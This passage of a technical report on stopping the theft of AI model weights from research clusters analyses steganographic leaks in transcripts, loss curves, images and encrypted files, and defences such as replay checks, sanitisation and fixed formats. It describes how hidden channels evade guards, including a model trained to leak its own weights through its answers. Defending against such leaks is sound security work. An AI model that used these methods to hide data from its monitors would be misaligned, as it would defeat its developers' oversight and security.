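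Karvonen and colleagues also tried comparing fingerprints of the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. These fingerprints reveal 4-bit compression after only two tokens, but they do not show whether someone tampered with the choice of tokens. An attacker could write any text, run it through the genuine model and submit the correct fingerprints, so this method would not stop them from hiding weights in the output.

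A guard must also decide how many suspicious tokens justify an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested this on four models in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Between 0.40 and 1.75 per cent of tokens from honest servers failed to match the replay, and 41 to 87 per cent of honest servers' answers contained at least one mismatch. They then turned Rinberg and colleagues' rule into an alarm that sounds at the first dangerous token. Within 250 answers, it falsely flagged nearly every honest server. It also missed every attacker who did not know the seed, because these attackers used only highly ranked tokens.

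Rinberg and colleagues did not propose such an alarm and left each developer to pool the evidence. The alarm's failure on honest servers is not surprising, because the 250 answers contained about 50,000 to 110,000 tokens, and even a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per token would produce 5 to 11 false alarms.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead keep a running score that starts at 1. The score can rise when an answer contains a mismatch too large for a near-tie to explain easily, and fall when an answer contains none. An alarm sounds if the score reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the prompts, model and equipment stay as they were during calibration.

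Simulated attackers who did not know the seed leaked 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, and this method caught all of them, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can hide data only where candidate tokens are nearly tied. On one model with about 30 billion parameters, the method caught all such attackers at 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On another model of similar size, whose honest runs varied more, it caught none at 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers.

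The next table converts these rates into the time needed to steal a 62.5 GB copy through transcripts alone. It assumes 2 GB of transcripts a day, or about 500 million tokens, as in the invented day of traffic. The rates come from different models and assumptions, so they show only the rough scale.

| Case | Bits per token | Payload per day | Time for 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful attacker, no recomputation | 1 | 62 MB | 2.7 years |
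| Limit measured by Rinberg and colleagues | 0.08 | 5 MB | 34 years |
| Leak that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues missed | 0.030 | 1.9 MB | 90 years |
| Theorem 5.3 | 0.02 | 1.2 MB | 137 years |

At these rates, an attacker could still steal a password or an encryption key in a day, but stealing the weights would take decades.

### Evaluation transcripts

None of these studies included exports from a research cluster, but evaluation transcripts are similar to the traffic they covered. Researchers can wait for a check, so the guard could replay every transcript before releasing it. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens. At $3, regenerating each day's 500 million tokens would cost $1,500, and replaying them in single passes should cost less.

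If the trusted machine regenerates the answers in full, the guard can release the new answers and discard the originals. The guard then needs no threshold, because nothing the attacker's software wrote leaves the cluster. The guard can also recalculate test scores from the checked transcripts without using the weights.

Evaluations in which a model uses a web browser or runs programs are harder to replay, because the verifier needs a trustworthy record of everything they returned. Many systems also generate text faster with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Rinberg et al. and Karvonen et al. both describe how to extend their checks to this technique, but neither group tested the extension. The models and software on a research cluster also change often, and the guard would have to measure the normal variation again each time.

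### Loss curves

A loss depends on the weights at that point in training, so the guard has to rerun part of the run to check it. The training software would save a checkpoint, a full copy of the training state, every few hundred steps. The guard would load a checkpoint, feed in the same data in the same order, and compare the new losses with the exported ones. It should also check that the rerun reproduces the next saved checkpoint, or an attacker could insert a false checkpoint.

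*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a similar check for customers who pay someone else to train a model. An auditor trains the model again and stores fingerprints of the weights along the way. If the two results differ, a binary search finds where the training runs diverged. For a run of 10,000 steps, the search takes about 14 comparisons.

Rounding is a bigger problem in training because each step starts from the previous step's weights, so small differences can grow. Suppose the software exports losses with seven significant digits, but reruns agree only on the first five even when no data is hidden. The guard cannot verify the last two digits, so they can still hold 6.6 bits per value, as much as in the opening example. The developer has to remove those digits or make training exactly repeatable.

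Repeating a computation exactly seems feasible. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a language model from China, describes GPU routines designed to give bit-for-bit identical results in training and inference (running a finished model). The developer reports minimal loss of speed. If a developer used such routines for every run whose results it exported, a rerun could expose a single altered digit.

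The verifier may also need the same hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that a correct computation may not match bit for bit on a different machine, or even on the same machine with a different schedule. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the trainer gives the auditor extra information to remove such differences. On a compromised cluster, the attacker could write that information, so the guard would have to make sure it could not be used to pass off altered digits as hardware differences.

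Repeatable inference has a longer public record, and its overhead varies widely. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation in outputs to batch size, the number of requests a GPU processes together. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company's routines gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, with an overhead of about 61.5 per cent. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34 per cent. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput fell by 56 per cent when one request that needed repeatable output forced a whole batch onto the slower routines.

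Newer systems are designed to avoid these routines. *CoRun* (2026) found that one operation ran up to 36 times slower with them. It gets repeatable results mainly by scheduling and padding batches. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape and keeps the standard routines. A research cluster could probably adopt this approach more easily than a public service because it can run evaluations in fixed-size batches.

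Both the original run and the rerun have to be repeatable, so any slowdown this causes affects every run the guard might check, even if it checks only a few.

Recomputation does not help check most of the unpredictable content in logs. A rerun takes a slightly different time and may use different memory addresses, so a mismatch in these values would not prove that data was hidden in them.

### Checking a random sample

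Rerunning all training would double the computing required, but a guard can catch a large theft by checking a small share of exported items. Suppose the guard reruns each item with a probability of 1 per cent, and an attacker has altered 300 items. If every rerun is conclusive, the guard has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one.

The table shows how many altered items it takes to reach that probability. The last column gives the most data the attacker could have sent by then, assuming that the payload fills every file and that files average 84 kB, as in the invented day of traffic.

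| Share of items rerun | Altered items for a 95% chance of detection | Largest payload sent by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 252 MB |
| 1% | 299 | 25 MB |
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 MB |

Even 252 MB is only 0.4 per cent of a 62.5 GB copy, so the guard could check a small sample after release and still catch the theft early, but a small secret could be sent out in full before the first check.

If each rerun exposes tampering only half the time, the attacker can alter about 600 items instead of 300 before facing the same risk of detection. Reruns can also raise false alarms. With 100,000 files a day, a 1 per cent sample requires 1,000 reruns, and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce 10 false alarms a day.

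The attacker could also put the payload in a few very large files. If ten files hold all 62.5 GB, a 1 per cent sample has a 10 per cent chance of including any of them. The guard should split large files into pieces and sample the pieces, or always check the largest files.

An attacker who can predict which files will be sampled will hide data only in the others. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a private random selection and a log that the attacker cannot alter.

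### What a matching output leaves open

To recompute transcripts or loss curves from a protected model, the verifier needs the model's weights, so the defender has to protect another machine that holds them. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the verifier's code simple, having an independent team run it, and letting it output little more than its verdicts. A guard that releases regenerated answers gives up that limit on output. In principle, cryptographic proofs could replace the rerun, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

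A match shows that the declared code, inputs and seed produce the file, but it doesn't rule out that an attacker chose them to hide data. An attacker who can choose the seed could use the sampling method described earlier, generating genuine answers until one happens to encode the right bits, and that answer would pass the check. To prevent this, a trusted component should choose the seeds and limit the number of retries.

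An attacker can hide a little more data in the settings. If they can freely choose eight digits of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, each run can carry about 27 bits. At 1,000 runs a day, that is only 3.3 kB a day.

The declared code is a much greater danger because the weights are among its inputs. A short program that prints the weights as a table of "measurements" would produce the same table on the verification server. Rinberg and colleagues say that their scheme does not protect against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. A model trained to hide data in its answers would also pass, because the replay uses the same model. Someone therefore has to review the code, the model's training and the purpose of the experiment before the guard can treat a match as evidence that the file is safe.

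## What can a guard do with images and encrypted files?

A guard cannot check a photograph or an encrypted file by recomputing it, because it has no reference copy of the photograph and cannot read the encrypted file without the key. It can instead sanitise images by changing every one enough to damage a hidden payload while keeping what the recipient needs. This removes the need to identify which images contain hidden data. Encrypted files need a different approach, because changing them usually makes them useless to the recipient.

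Researchers call a guard that alters traffic an active warden, after the warden in Simmons's prison. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which developed active wardens for computer networks, argued that a defender who relies on detection may respond only after substantial damage has occurred. Altering files to remove hidden data, or sanitisation, also raises no false alarms, but every legitimate file loses some quality.

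### How much change a recipient can accept

*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) introduced minimal requisite fidelity, the level of fidelity that users still find acceptable but that destroys hidden messages. Rounding a loss table to two decimals, as described earlier, meets both conditions if colleagues do not need the later digits.

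How well this works depends on the carrier. The rules for a network packet define what each field means, so a warden can rewrite any field whose value makes no difference to the recipient. Fisk and colleagues conclude that a warden can eliminate certain covert channels in structured carriers. Images have no comparable rules, so the warden is limited to changes that people won't see. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a guard handling complex data can only reduce the bandwidth of hidden channels.

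Official guidance offers little help with how to sanitise transfers. myctrl.tools' *AC-4(25) Data Sanitization* reproduces a NIST control under which organisations should sanitise transfers to minimise data encoded by steganography, but the control's explanatory note describes wiping storage devices.

Besides the picture, an image file may contain comments, a preview, or the time and place of a photograph. A guard can take the file apart, discard everything that does not conform to the rules for its type, and build a new file from the rest. The Australian guide calls this content disarm and reconstruction. The rules differ between formats, and the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, has listed separate guides for PNG images and for EXIF, the format cameras use to record details such as time and place. Rebuilding the file removes data hidden around the picture but does not change the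 pixels.

### How much a noisy bit can still carry

If an attacker fills the lowest bit of every colour value in a one-million-pixel image, the image holds 375 kB of payload. The guard can damage this payload by flipping each of these bits with probability p. The partner then receives a message with errors and does not know where they are. The share of the capacity that remains is

1 − h(p)

where h(p), as before, is the entropy of a biased coin that lands heads with probability p.

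| Share of lowest bits flipped | Capacity left | Room in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 375 kB |
| 10% | 53% | 199 kB |
| 25% | 19% | 71 kB |
| 40% | 3% | 11 kB |
| 50% | 0% | none |
| 100% | 100% | 375 kB |

Flipping every bit achieves nothing, because the partner can flip them all back.

An attacker can get close to these limits with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the recipient can repair mistakes. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) names two families of code that work near the limit, and recommends using this capacity to summarize how much noise a hidden message can withstand. *StegaStamp* (2019) had already applied the formula to bits hidden in photographs.

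Flipping 40 per cent of the bits has the same effect as replacing 80 per cent of them with fresh random bits, since half of the replacements happen to match the old value. If the partner knew which 20 per cent the guard had left alone, those bits could carry 20 per cent of the original payload instead of 3 per cent. Replacing them all is simpler and safer. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023) points out that a censor can do this to every uncompressed image. Setting all the bits to zero also works and makes the files easier to compress.

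In the invented day of research traffic, the lowest bits of the images could hold 125 MB. If the guard flipped 40 per cent of those bits at random, about 3.6 MB of room would remain, and randomising all of them would leave none. The attacker could then move the payload to the next bit up. The guard can randomise that bit too, but the noise soon becomes visible as more bits are randomised. Randomising the lowest bit changes a colour value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, while randomising the lowest four can change it by as much as 15.

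### Recompressing, resizing and rebuilding images

Other treatments alter the whole picture. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and resizing or blurring mixes neighbouring pixels. A neural network can also rebuild the picture.

Frants and Agaian (2025) compared several of these treatments in *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*. They used Pulsar, which hides data in an image while a diffusion model creates it, to generate 64 images of 256 by 256 pixels, each with an 8 kB hidden message. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Their own treatment adds a little noise, uses a diffusion model to calculate the small change most likely to disrupt decoding, and then removes the noise.

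The similarity score in the table is 1 if the treated image is identical to the original.

| Treatment | Messages destroyed | Average share of bits wrong | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 29% | 1.000 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89% | 49% | 0.989 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 100% | 49% | 0.967 |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 59% | 48% | 0.964 |
| Mild blur | 13% | 47% | 0.980 |
| Strong blur | 100% | 49% | 0.870 |
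| Adding and removing a little noise | 8% | 47% | 0.997 |
| Frants and Agaian's targeted change | 98% | 49% | 0.994 |

JPEG compression at quality 70 destroyed every message in about 2 milliseconds per image. The targeted change did almost as well with less visible damage, but took 83 milliseconds per image. A research cluster could easily handle the extra processing time, because the 1 GB of images in the invented day is only about 330 pictures.

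The share of messages destroyed depends heavily on the definition of recovery. Frants and Agaian counted a message as recovered if up to 48 per cent of its bits were wrong, although random guessing gets 50 per cent wrong. With 47 per cent of bits wrong, only about 0.3 per cent of the capacity remains, according to the noisy-bit formula. The weak treatments therefore did more damage than the second column suggests. But these error rates come from one decoder, and an attacker with a better error-correcting code might recover more. Even the untreated images had 29 per cent of bits wrong, which suggests that the messages were too long for the hiding method.

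Adding noise to an image removes hidden data less reliably than using a neural network trained to rebuild images. In tests of three kinds of hiding method, *SUDS* (2023) found that noise worked 33 per cent of the time and the network worked every time. The network was trained without examples of the hiding methods.

The rebuilt images lost quality as the pictures became more complex. Robinette, Moyer and Johnson (2023), in *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models*, therefore used a diffusion model instead. Their system adds heavy noise to the submitted image and then removes it, so much of the fine detail comes from the model rather than the sender. On 1,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, it removed the data hidden by all three kinds of method. Its average squared error relative to the original pictures was about half that of the earlier network.

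This experiment hid pictures inside other pictures. Robinette and colleagues counted a hidden picture as removed if its correlation with the original was 0.30 or less, where 1 means identical. That is a reasonable test for a picture but a lenient one for weights. For a payload of random bits, a correlation of 0.30 means 35 per cent of the bits are wrong, which still leaves almost 7 per cent of the hidden channel's capacity.

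Learned reconstruction can also interfere with research. A team that exports samples to study the flaws of its own image model might instead study flaws that the guard's model introduced. The team could examine the originals inside the cluster and export sanitised copies only as illustrations.

### Payloads designed to survive

An attacker who expects sanitisation can hide less data in each image so that the data is more likely to survive. Invisible watermarks show that this is possible. They hide a short message in an image, such as the identity of the user who generated it, and are designed to survive ordinary editing.

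Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, tested three watermarking systems on 10,000 images. They measured how many message bits each hidden bit could still convey after the images were altered. For one system, PixelSeal, the figure fell only from 0.96 to 0.88 after JPEG compression at quality 50, and was 0.75 after cropping. For another, TrustMark, it was 0.95 after the same compression but zero after cropping or a quarter turn. *SpecGuard* (2025) reports that 96 per cent of its watermark bits were still correct after an upload to LinkedIn.

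These messages are very short. Gesny and Giboulot report a previous state of the art of 256 bits per image, and their own system reaches at most 656. At 656 bits (82 bytes) per image, the 330 images in the invented day could carry about 27 kB instead of 125 MB. Stealing a 62.5 GB copy through images alone would then take more than 6,000 years.

That figure probably understates how much data a thief could hide. The thief's payload has to survive only the guard's treatment, rather than the many kinds of editing a watermark must survive, and the thief may be able to test it against that treatment inside the cluster. Earlier work cited by Gesny and Giboulot also found that current watermarks fall far short of the theoretical capacity of images. However, increasing capacity may reduce image quality, cause more errors or make the watermark less robust, according to the survey *Secure and Robust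 Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025).

Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, showed that the number of errors needed to disrupt a hidden channel grows no faster than the square root of the carrier's length. Spreading a message over a larger carrier therefore makes it less robust. This result gives the defender limited help here because it covers channels without a secret key, and the attacker and the partner agreed on a key in advance.

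Finding a watermark would not prove theft either. Google DeepMind, Meta and Adobe have all developed image watermarks, and a developer might add one to everything its model generates. A guard with the watermark key could check whether the watermark carries the expected message.

Some hidden data will survive any changes a guard can make to an image while keeping it acceptable to the recipient. For example, if an attacker can choose whether an image generator draws a cat or a dog, that choice conveys one bit, and the guard cannot remove it without ruining the picture.

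### Redrawing charts

The guard can redraw a chart so that none of the submitted image's pixels leave the cluster. The researcher sends the numbers and the chart type, and the guard draws a new chart with its own software, colours and fonts. To defend against malicious files, the Australian guide recommends a related technique, converting files to another format that keeps the useful information but changes the underlying data. Applying it to outgoing charts is this report's inference.

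The payload can then be hidden only in the numbers and the few settings that the researcher controls. A curve drawn across 1,000 columns of pixels, with 1,000 possible heights in each, can hold at most 10 bits per column, or 1.25 kB in total. That is 1/300 of what the lowest bits of the same image could hold. The true limit is lower, because a loss curve that jumped randomly from one column to the next would look wrong.

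The guard should round the numbers before drawing a chart. Plotting software often smooths the edges of lines, and the resulting shades of grey can reveal differences smaller than a pixel. Vector formats such as SVG can reveal more, because they store the coordinates themselves and could include all the original digits. If a table of the same rounded numbers is also being sent out, a chart in a fixed style adds no more room for hidden data.

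Redrawing does not work for photographs or samples from an image model. If the guard cannot recompute a sample from its seed, it has to sanitise the pixels, which still leaves some room for hidden data.

### Why a guard cannot judge an encrypted file

A simple cipher shows why encryption hides everything about a file's contents. The sender takes a key of random bits, the same length as the file, and flips each bit of the file where the key has a 1. Every possible result is equally likely, whatever the file contained, so someone without the key learns nothing from the result except its length.

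Practical ciphers stretch a short key, often 256 bits, into a long stream of bits and combine it with the file in a similar way. The stream is not truly random, but cryptographers design it so that any efficient test should flag encrypted files and random strings of the same length with almost exactly the same probability. Trying every 256-bit key would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts.

Without the key, a scanner cannot distinguish encrypted weights from encrypted loss curves by their contents. The guard can still see who sent the file, when, and how large it is. A 60 GB archive from someone who normally exports small tables is suspicious whatever it contains, but a file of ordinary size would not stand out in this way.

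Sanitisation does not help, because changing an encrypted file usually prevents the honest recipient from decrypting it.

### Refusing, decrypting or encrypting at the guard

One control in NIST's *SP 800-53*, as reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, requires organisations to prevent encrypted information from bypassing their flow checks, for example by decrypting or blocking it. The control also counts encoded data as encrypted if the filters do not recognise it. This is a sensible rule for a guard that cannot tell encrypted data from random data, because the guard can refuse whatever it cannot read.

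The simplest option is to refuse files that look random, such as encrypted ones, and this policy would probably work for most exports from a research cluster. Researchers may want to encrypt unpublished results before sending them to a colleague, but they can do so after the guard has checked the file. A few legitimate unencrypted files also look random, such as lists of random numbers used in an experiment. The researcher could export the seed instead, if a trusted component chose it.

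If the guard accepts encrypted files, it needs the key to inspect them. It also has to open every nested archive in the decrypted file, because an attacker could put a second layer of encryption under the first. The Australian guide requires guards to break and inspect encrypted data and to process embedded files individually.

Even after inspecting the contents, the guard should not forward the encrypted file it received. The attacker's software created that file, and a correct encryption of a harmless table can still carry hidden data.

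### Hidden data in the encryption itself

Encrypting the same table twice should produce two different files, or an observer could tell that the sender had repeated a message. Encryption software therefore uses a new random value each time, often 128 bits long, and stores it unencrypted with the result. Malicious software can replace this value with 128 bits of encrypted payload, which look just as random. The recipient can still decrypt the table, and a guard that holds the key will find nothing wrong with it.

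Simmons called this kind of hidden route a subliminal channel. In 2014 Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway studied software altered to leak secrets this way and named the technique an algorithm substitution attack. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017) proved a strict relationship between such attacks and secret-key steganography, so the limits on detecting hidden data in files should also apply to encrypted output.

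An attacker can hide little data in a file that has only one random value. With 100,000 files a day and 16 bytes in each, an attacker could send 1.6 MB a day and would need 107 years to copy 62.5 GB. If the file format instead splits files into 1 kB pieces, each with its own random value, the attacker could hide about 134 MB in the 8.4 GB of daily exports and finish the copy in about 15 months.

An attacker might also let some files fail to decrypt. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* reports that later researchers criticised the 2014 analysis for assuming that altered software always produces valid encryptions. A guard can enforce this assumption if it decrypts every file and rejects all failures, but not if it checks only a sample.

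### Replacing the randomness

Some encryption schemes let the guard replace the sender's randomness without knowing the key. Cryptographers call a device that does this a reverse firewall, because it protects against leaks from the machine behind it.

In one well-known public-key scheme, called ElGamal, the sender picks a random number r and encrypts a message m as the pair

(gʳ, m × hʳ)

where g and h are public values. The guard picks its own random number s, multiplies the first part by gˢ and the second by hˢ, and obtains

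(gʳ⁺ˢ, m × hʳ⁺ˢ)

This is a valid encryption of the same message, with r + s in place of r. The sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so if every value of s is equally likely, every value of r + s is equally likely too. This removes whatever the attacker encoded in r, and the recipient decrypts the message as usual.

However, a reverse firewall does not change m, so if m is a fragment of the weights, the recipient still gets it intact. The technique is therefore useful only if something else has checked the contents. It also suits few large files, because schemes like this are slow and most fast ciphers come with a check that makes the recipient reject any altered file.

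*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related device for AI data centres. It is a gateway meant to let an outside inspector verify what a data centre has computed, even though the inspector and the operator do not trust each other. The gateway overwrites the freely chosen fields of network packets with new random values. Fixed values would be easier to verify, but their predictability could let an outsider hijack a connection.

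Whoever generates the new values could also hide data in them, so both sides help generate them. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. Cankaya and colleagues note that freely chosen encryption keys could carry data too, and suggest generating them the same way. The design is so far only a specification. Its packets would also still contain data that can't be verified, such as detailed temperature readings, which rules would have to limit.

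A developer that trusts its own guard can use a simpler arrangement. The researcher submits the file unencrypted, and the guard checks it, sanitises it if necessary, and then encrypts it with a key and a random value it generates itself. The attacker's software has no part in the encryption, so the developer can use any standard cipher. The guard should take the recipients' public keys from an approved list, because an attacker who could submit new ones could hide data in them.

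Digital signatures need the same treatment because many signature schemes also use a random value, and researchers have extended algorithm substitution attacks to these schemes. The guard can verify the researcher's signature, remove it, and add its own to the released file.

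## How far do fixed, low-entropy formats limit the leak?

A guard that redraws charts and picks its own encryption keys removes the attacker's choices one at a time. It can also list every message that may leave the cluster and refuse everything else. The length of that list limits the leak even if nobody detects the attack.

If each experiment may send out only the word "passed" or "failed", an attacker who controls the experiment can use that word to send an outside partner one bit of the weights. With four permitted words, the attacker could send two bits, and with 1,024, ten bits. In general, if the guard permits M distinct messages, one message reveals at most log₂ M bits.

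### Why counting messages is enough

The limit follows from how well the partner can guess the secret. Let V be the probability of the secret's most likely value. Without a message, the partner guesses correctly with probability at most V. If M different messages could arrive, the partner can prepare one guess for each, which gives at most M different values. The partner can succeed only if the secret is one of those values, and each has probability at most V, so the chance of success is at most M × V.

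Each bit of information can at best double the chance of a correct guess, so raising that chance by a factor of M takes at least log₂ M bits. For example, a thief who guesses a random 256-bit key succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. After the thief receives one message chosen from a list of 1,024, which carries at most ten bits, the probability is at most 2⁻²⁴⁶. This limit holds whatever encoding or computer the thief uses.

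Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a program's outputs reveal about its secret inputs. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, defined the leak as the increase in the chance of guessing the secret correctly, measured in bits. He proved that the leak is exactly log₂ of the number of possible outputs if all secrets are equally likely and the program always gives the same output for the same secret. His more general formula, which covers programs that make random choices and secrets that are not equally likely, implies that the leak is at most that number.

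*Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a long-standing debate over whether to measure leaks by ordinary (Shannon) entropy or by min-entropy. One of Smith's examples shows why the choice can matter. A program holds a random 128-bit key. It prints the whole key if the last three bits are all zero, and otherwise prints the number 1. Measured by Shannon entropy, the program leaks only about 16 bits, even though a thief who sees the output learns the entire key one time in eight. Measured by min-entropy, it leaks about 125 bits.

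A defender who counts the possible messages does not have to choose between the two measures, because log₂ M is an upper limit on both. The program in the example has slightly more than 2¹²⁵ possible outputs, so a defender could have seen the danger from the count alone.

The limits on separate messages add up. If each of k messages comes from a list of M, there are Mᵏ possible sequences, so the messages together reveal at most k × log₂ M bits. This holds even if the attacker chooses each message based on earlier ones, because Mᵏ counts every possible sequence.

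The sum is a maximum, and real leaks can be much smaller. Smith compares two ways of asking about a secret number, each leaking one bit per answer by his measure. Ten guesses at its exact value distinguish at most 11 cases, while ten well-chosen questions like "is it larger than this?" distinguish 1,024. Because an attacker inside the cluster designs the messages, a defender should plan for the maximum.

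Sending a summary instead of individual results greatly lowers the limit. In another of Smith's examples, an election with k voters publishes only the number of votes for one candidate, which leaks log₂(k + 1) bits. By the same arithmetic, the earlier report of 1,000 test results can carry at most 1,000 bits if it lists every result, but just under ten if it gives only the number of passes.

### Permitted messages and honest frequencies

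The entropy of honest traffic limits only an attacker who has to stay hidden. If the guard wouldn't notice, the attacker can send rare messages as often as common ones, and Smith points out that outputs convey the most information when they are all equally likely.

Suppose each training run reports 50 event codes, each with one of 256 values. In honest runs, 99 per cent of the codes mean "normal" and the other 255 values share the remaining 1 per cent equally. A cluster with 1,000 daily runs sends 50,000 codes a day.

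| Attacker's behaviour | Codes other than "normal" per day | Payload per day |
|---|---|---|
| Matches honest frequencies | 500 | 1.0 kB |
| Doubles the share of other codes | 1,000 | 1.9 kB |
| Uses every code equally often | 49,800 | 50 kB |

The format alone guarantees only the limit in the last row, but monitoring can push the attacker towards the first. If the codes were independent, the honest count would typically vary by about 22 around 500, so a guard that counted them would easily notice a count of 1,000. Real faults come in clusters, since one broken switch can disturb hundreds of runs, so the guard would have to tolerate more variation, but it would still notice a count of 49,800.

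Pairing a fixed format with a monitor can reduce the false alarms that make scanners hard to use. If the format already keeps the worst-case leak small, the defender can set the monitor to flag only large departures from normal traffic, and accept that it will miss small ones.

### Designing a format

Guards have long handled fixed-format traffic. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists fixed-format messages between government and military systems as a common use of cross-domain systems. One control in NIST's catalogue calls for filters that require "fully enumerated formats", with limits on file sizes, field lengths and permitted characters. Applying this to research results is an inference, but a loss curve shows how it could work.

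The original curve has a 32-bit value at each of 10,000 steps, or 40 kB in total. The developer first decides which quantities every run reports and in what order. Each number's position then identifies it, so the file needs no column names, comments or units.

Next, the guard keeps 200 points instead of 10,000, one for every 50 steps. This leaves 6,400 bits. The guard itself has to choose which steps to keep, because an attacker who could pick any 200 of the 10,000 could convey about 1,400 bits through the selection alone.

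The developer then sets a range and a precision. If the guard accepts only losses from 0.00 to 10.23 in steps of 0.01, each point has 1,024 possible values and takes 10 bits. The curve now holds at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, which is 1/160 of the original. The false loss of 2.31478 in the opening example and the true loss of 2.31452 both become 2.31.

Some researchers need to see differences smaller than 0.01, especially late in training, when losses change slowly. A range from 1.500 to 2.523 in steps of 0.001 also has 1,024 values. The developer can offer several such ranges, provided it counts the choice of range as part of the leak. Choosing among sixteen ranges adds four bits to each curve.

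Event codes replace logs. The run sends a number from an agreed list instead of a line of text. For example, 17 might mean that a machine ran out of memory. Software outside the cluster looks up the number and displays the explanation. The run does not send exact times, durations or memory addresses.

The guard also needs a canonical form, a single permitted way of writing each value. Software can write the same loss as 2.31, 2.310, +2.31 or 231e-2, and a choice among these four spellings conveys two bits without changing the number. NIST recommends reading the data into a standard internal form and writing it out again from that form. It lists this conversion among the most effective ways to stop attacks and "large classes of data exfiltration".

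This design excludes free text and submitted images. NIST's guidance on content filters, reproduced on myctrl.tools, says a filter can check a field against a list or a range of values. Pictures, sound and ordinary prose lack the structure these checks need. Researchers can still have charts, because the guard can redraw them from the released numbers.

A machine can enforce rules like these even if the software that wrote the file can't be trusted. *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* (Cliche, Brock and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built into a reprogrammable chip. It drops any message that breaks the formal rules of JSON, a common text format for data. The chip can check 24 million bits per second, far more than the restricted traffic below requires.

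Valid JSON is a loose format, however. The test files contained random names and values, and such a file can satisfy every rule while being full of payload. The filter also forwards valid messages unchanged, so different spellings of the same content would all get through. The method works for other sets of rules, so a developer could write a much narrower set that allows only the agreed fields and a single spelling.

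### The example day with a fixed format

In the earlier example, a cluster with 1,000 training runs released 8.4 GB a day, and a careful attacker could hide about 330 MB of payload in it. Suppose the same cluster uses the new format, and each run reports 10 metrics at 200 points, 50 event codes and 100 evaluation scores.

| Content | Values per day | Bits per value | Most it can carry per day |
|---|---|---|---|
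| Metrics | 2,000,000 | 10 | 2.5 MB |
| Event codes | 50,000 | 8 | 50 kB |
| Evaluation scores | 100,000 | 10 | 125 kB |
| Total | | | about 2.7 MB |

The total is about 250 bits per second. At that rate, 1 TB would take about 1,000 years to send, even if every value in every file were payload and nobody noticed that the results were nonsense. A 250 GB copy would take about 256 years and a 62.5 GB copy about 64. Even if a thief could compress the weights a hundredfold, the resulting 10 GB would take about ten years.

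Unlike the estimates for the unrestricted day, these times need no assumption about the attacker's skill or caution.

A developer that only wants to keep a 250 GB payload from leaking for two years could allow 340 MB a day, as calculated earlier. The format's traffic is well below that limit, so the developer could allow finer rounding or more points. For a 10 GB payload, the limit over two years is about 14 MB a day, still about five times the example's traffic.

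The number of runs matters as much as the size of each record. Thiergart and colleagues describe a company close to fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5, and AI systems might start far more experiments than people do. At 100,000 runs a day, the same format allows 270 MB a day, and the 250 GB copy would take about two and a half years to send. The attacker may also be able to start extra runs. The developer therefore has to limit how many records leave each day, as well as what each may contain.

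The limit applies to what the partner learns from the traffic. A thief who already has an earlier version of the model, or the public model it was built from, might need far fewer bits to reconstruct the new one. The payload sizes above assume the thief starts with nothing.

### Choices the format leaves open

The calculation is right only if the defender counts every choice that the attacker can make and the partner can see. Some are easy to overlook because they do not look like content.

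If the 1,000 files carry run numbers that let the partner tell them apart, the attacker could send about 1 kB a day through the order of the files, without altering a single value. There are 1,000! possible orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1), so the choice of order can encode log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits. The guard can prevent this by sorting the files by run number before it sends them, if a trusted component assigns the numbers.

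The next table shows what several such choices would add to the day's 21.4 million bits.

| Choice left to the attacker | Extra bits per day |
|---|---|
| Order of the 1,000 files | 8,530 |
| Which 10 metrics each run reports, from a menu of 100 | 44,000 |
| A 20-character name for each file, in letters and digits | 103,000 |
| Four ways of writing each metric and score | 4.2 million |
| A 1,000-character note with each run | 6.6 million |
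| Which 200 steps each curve shows | 14 million |

The figure for notes assumes the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard, so each character can carry up to 6.57 bits and a 1,000-character note up to 6,570. A designer might add one comment box per run without much thought, and it would raise the total by almost a third.

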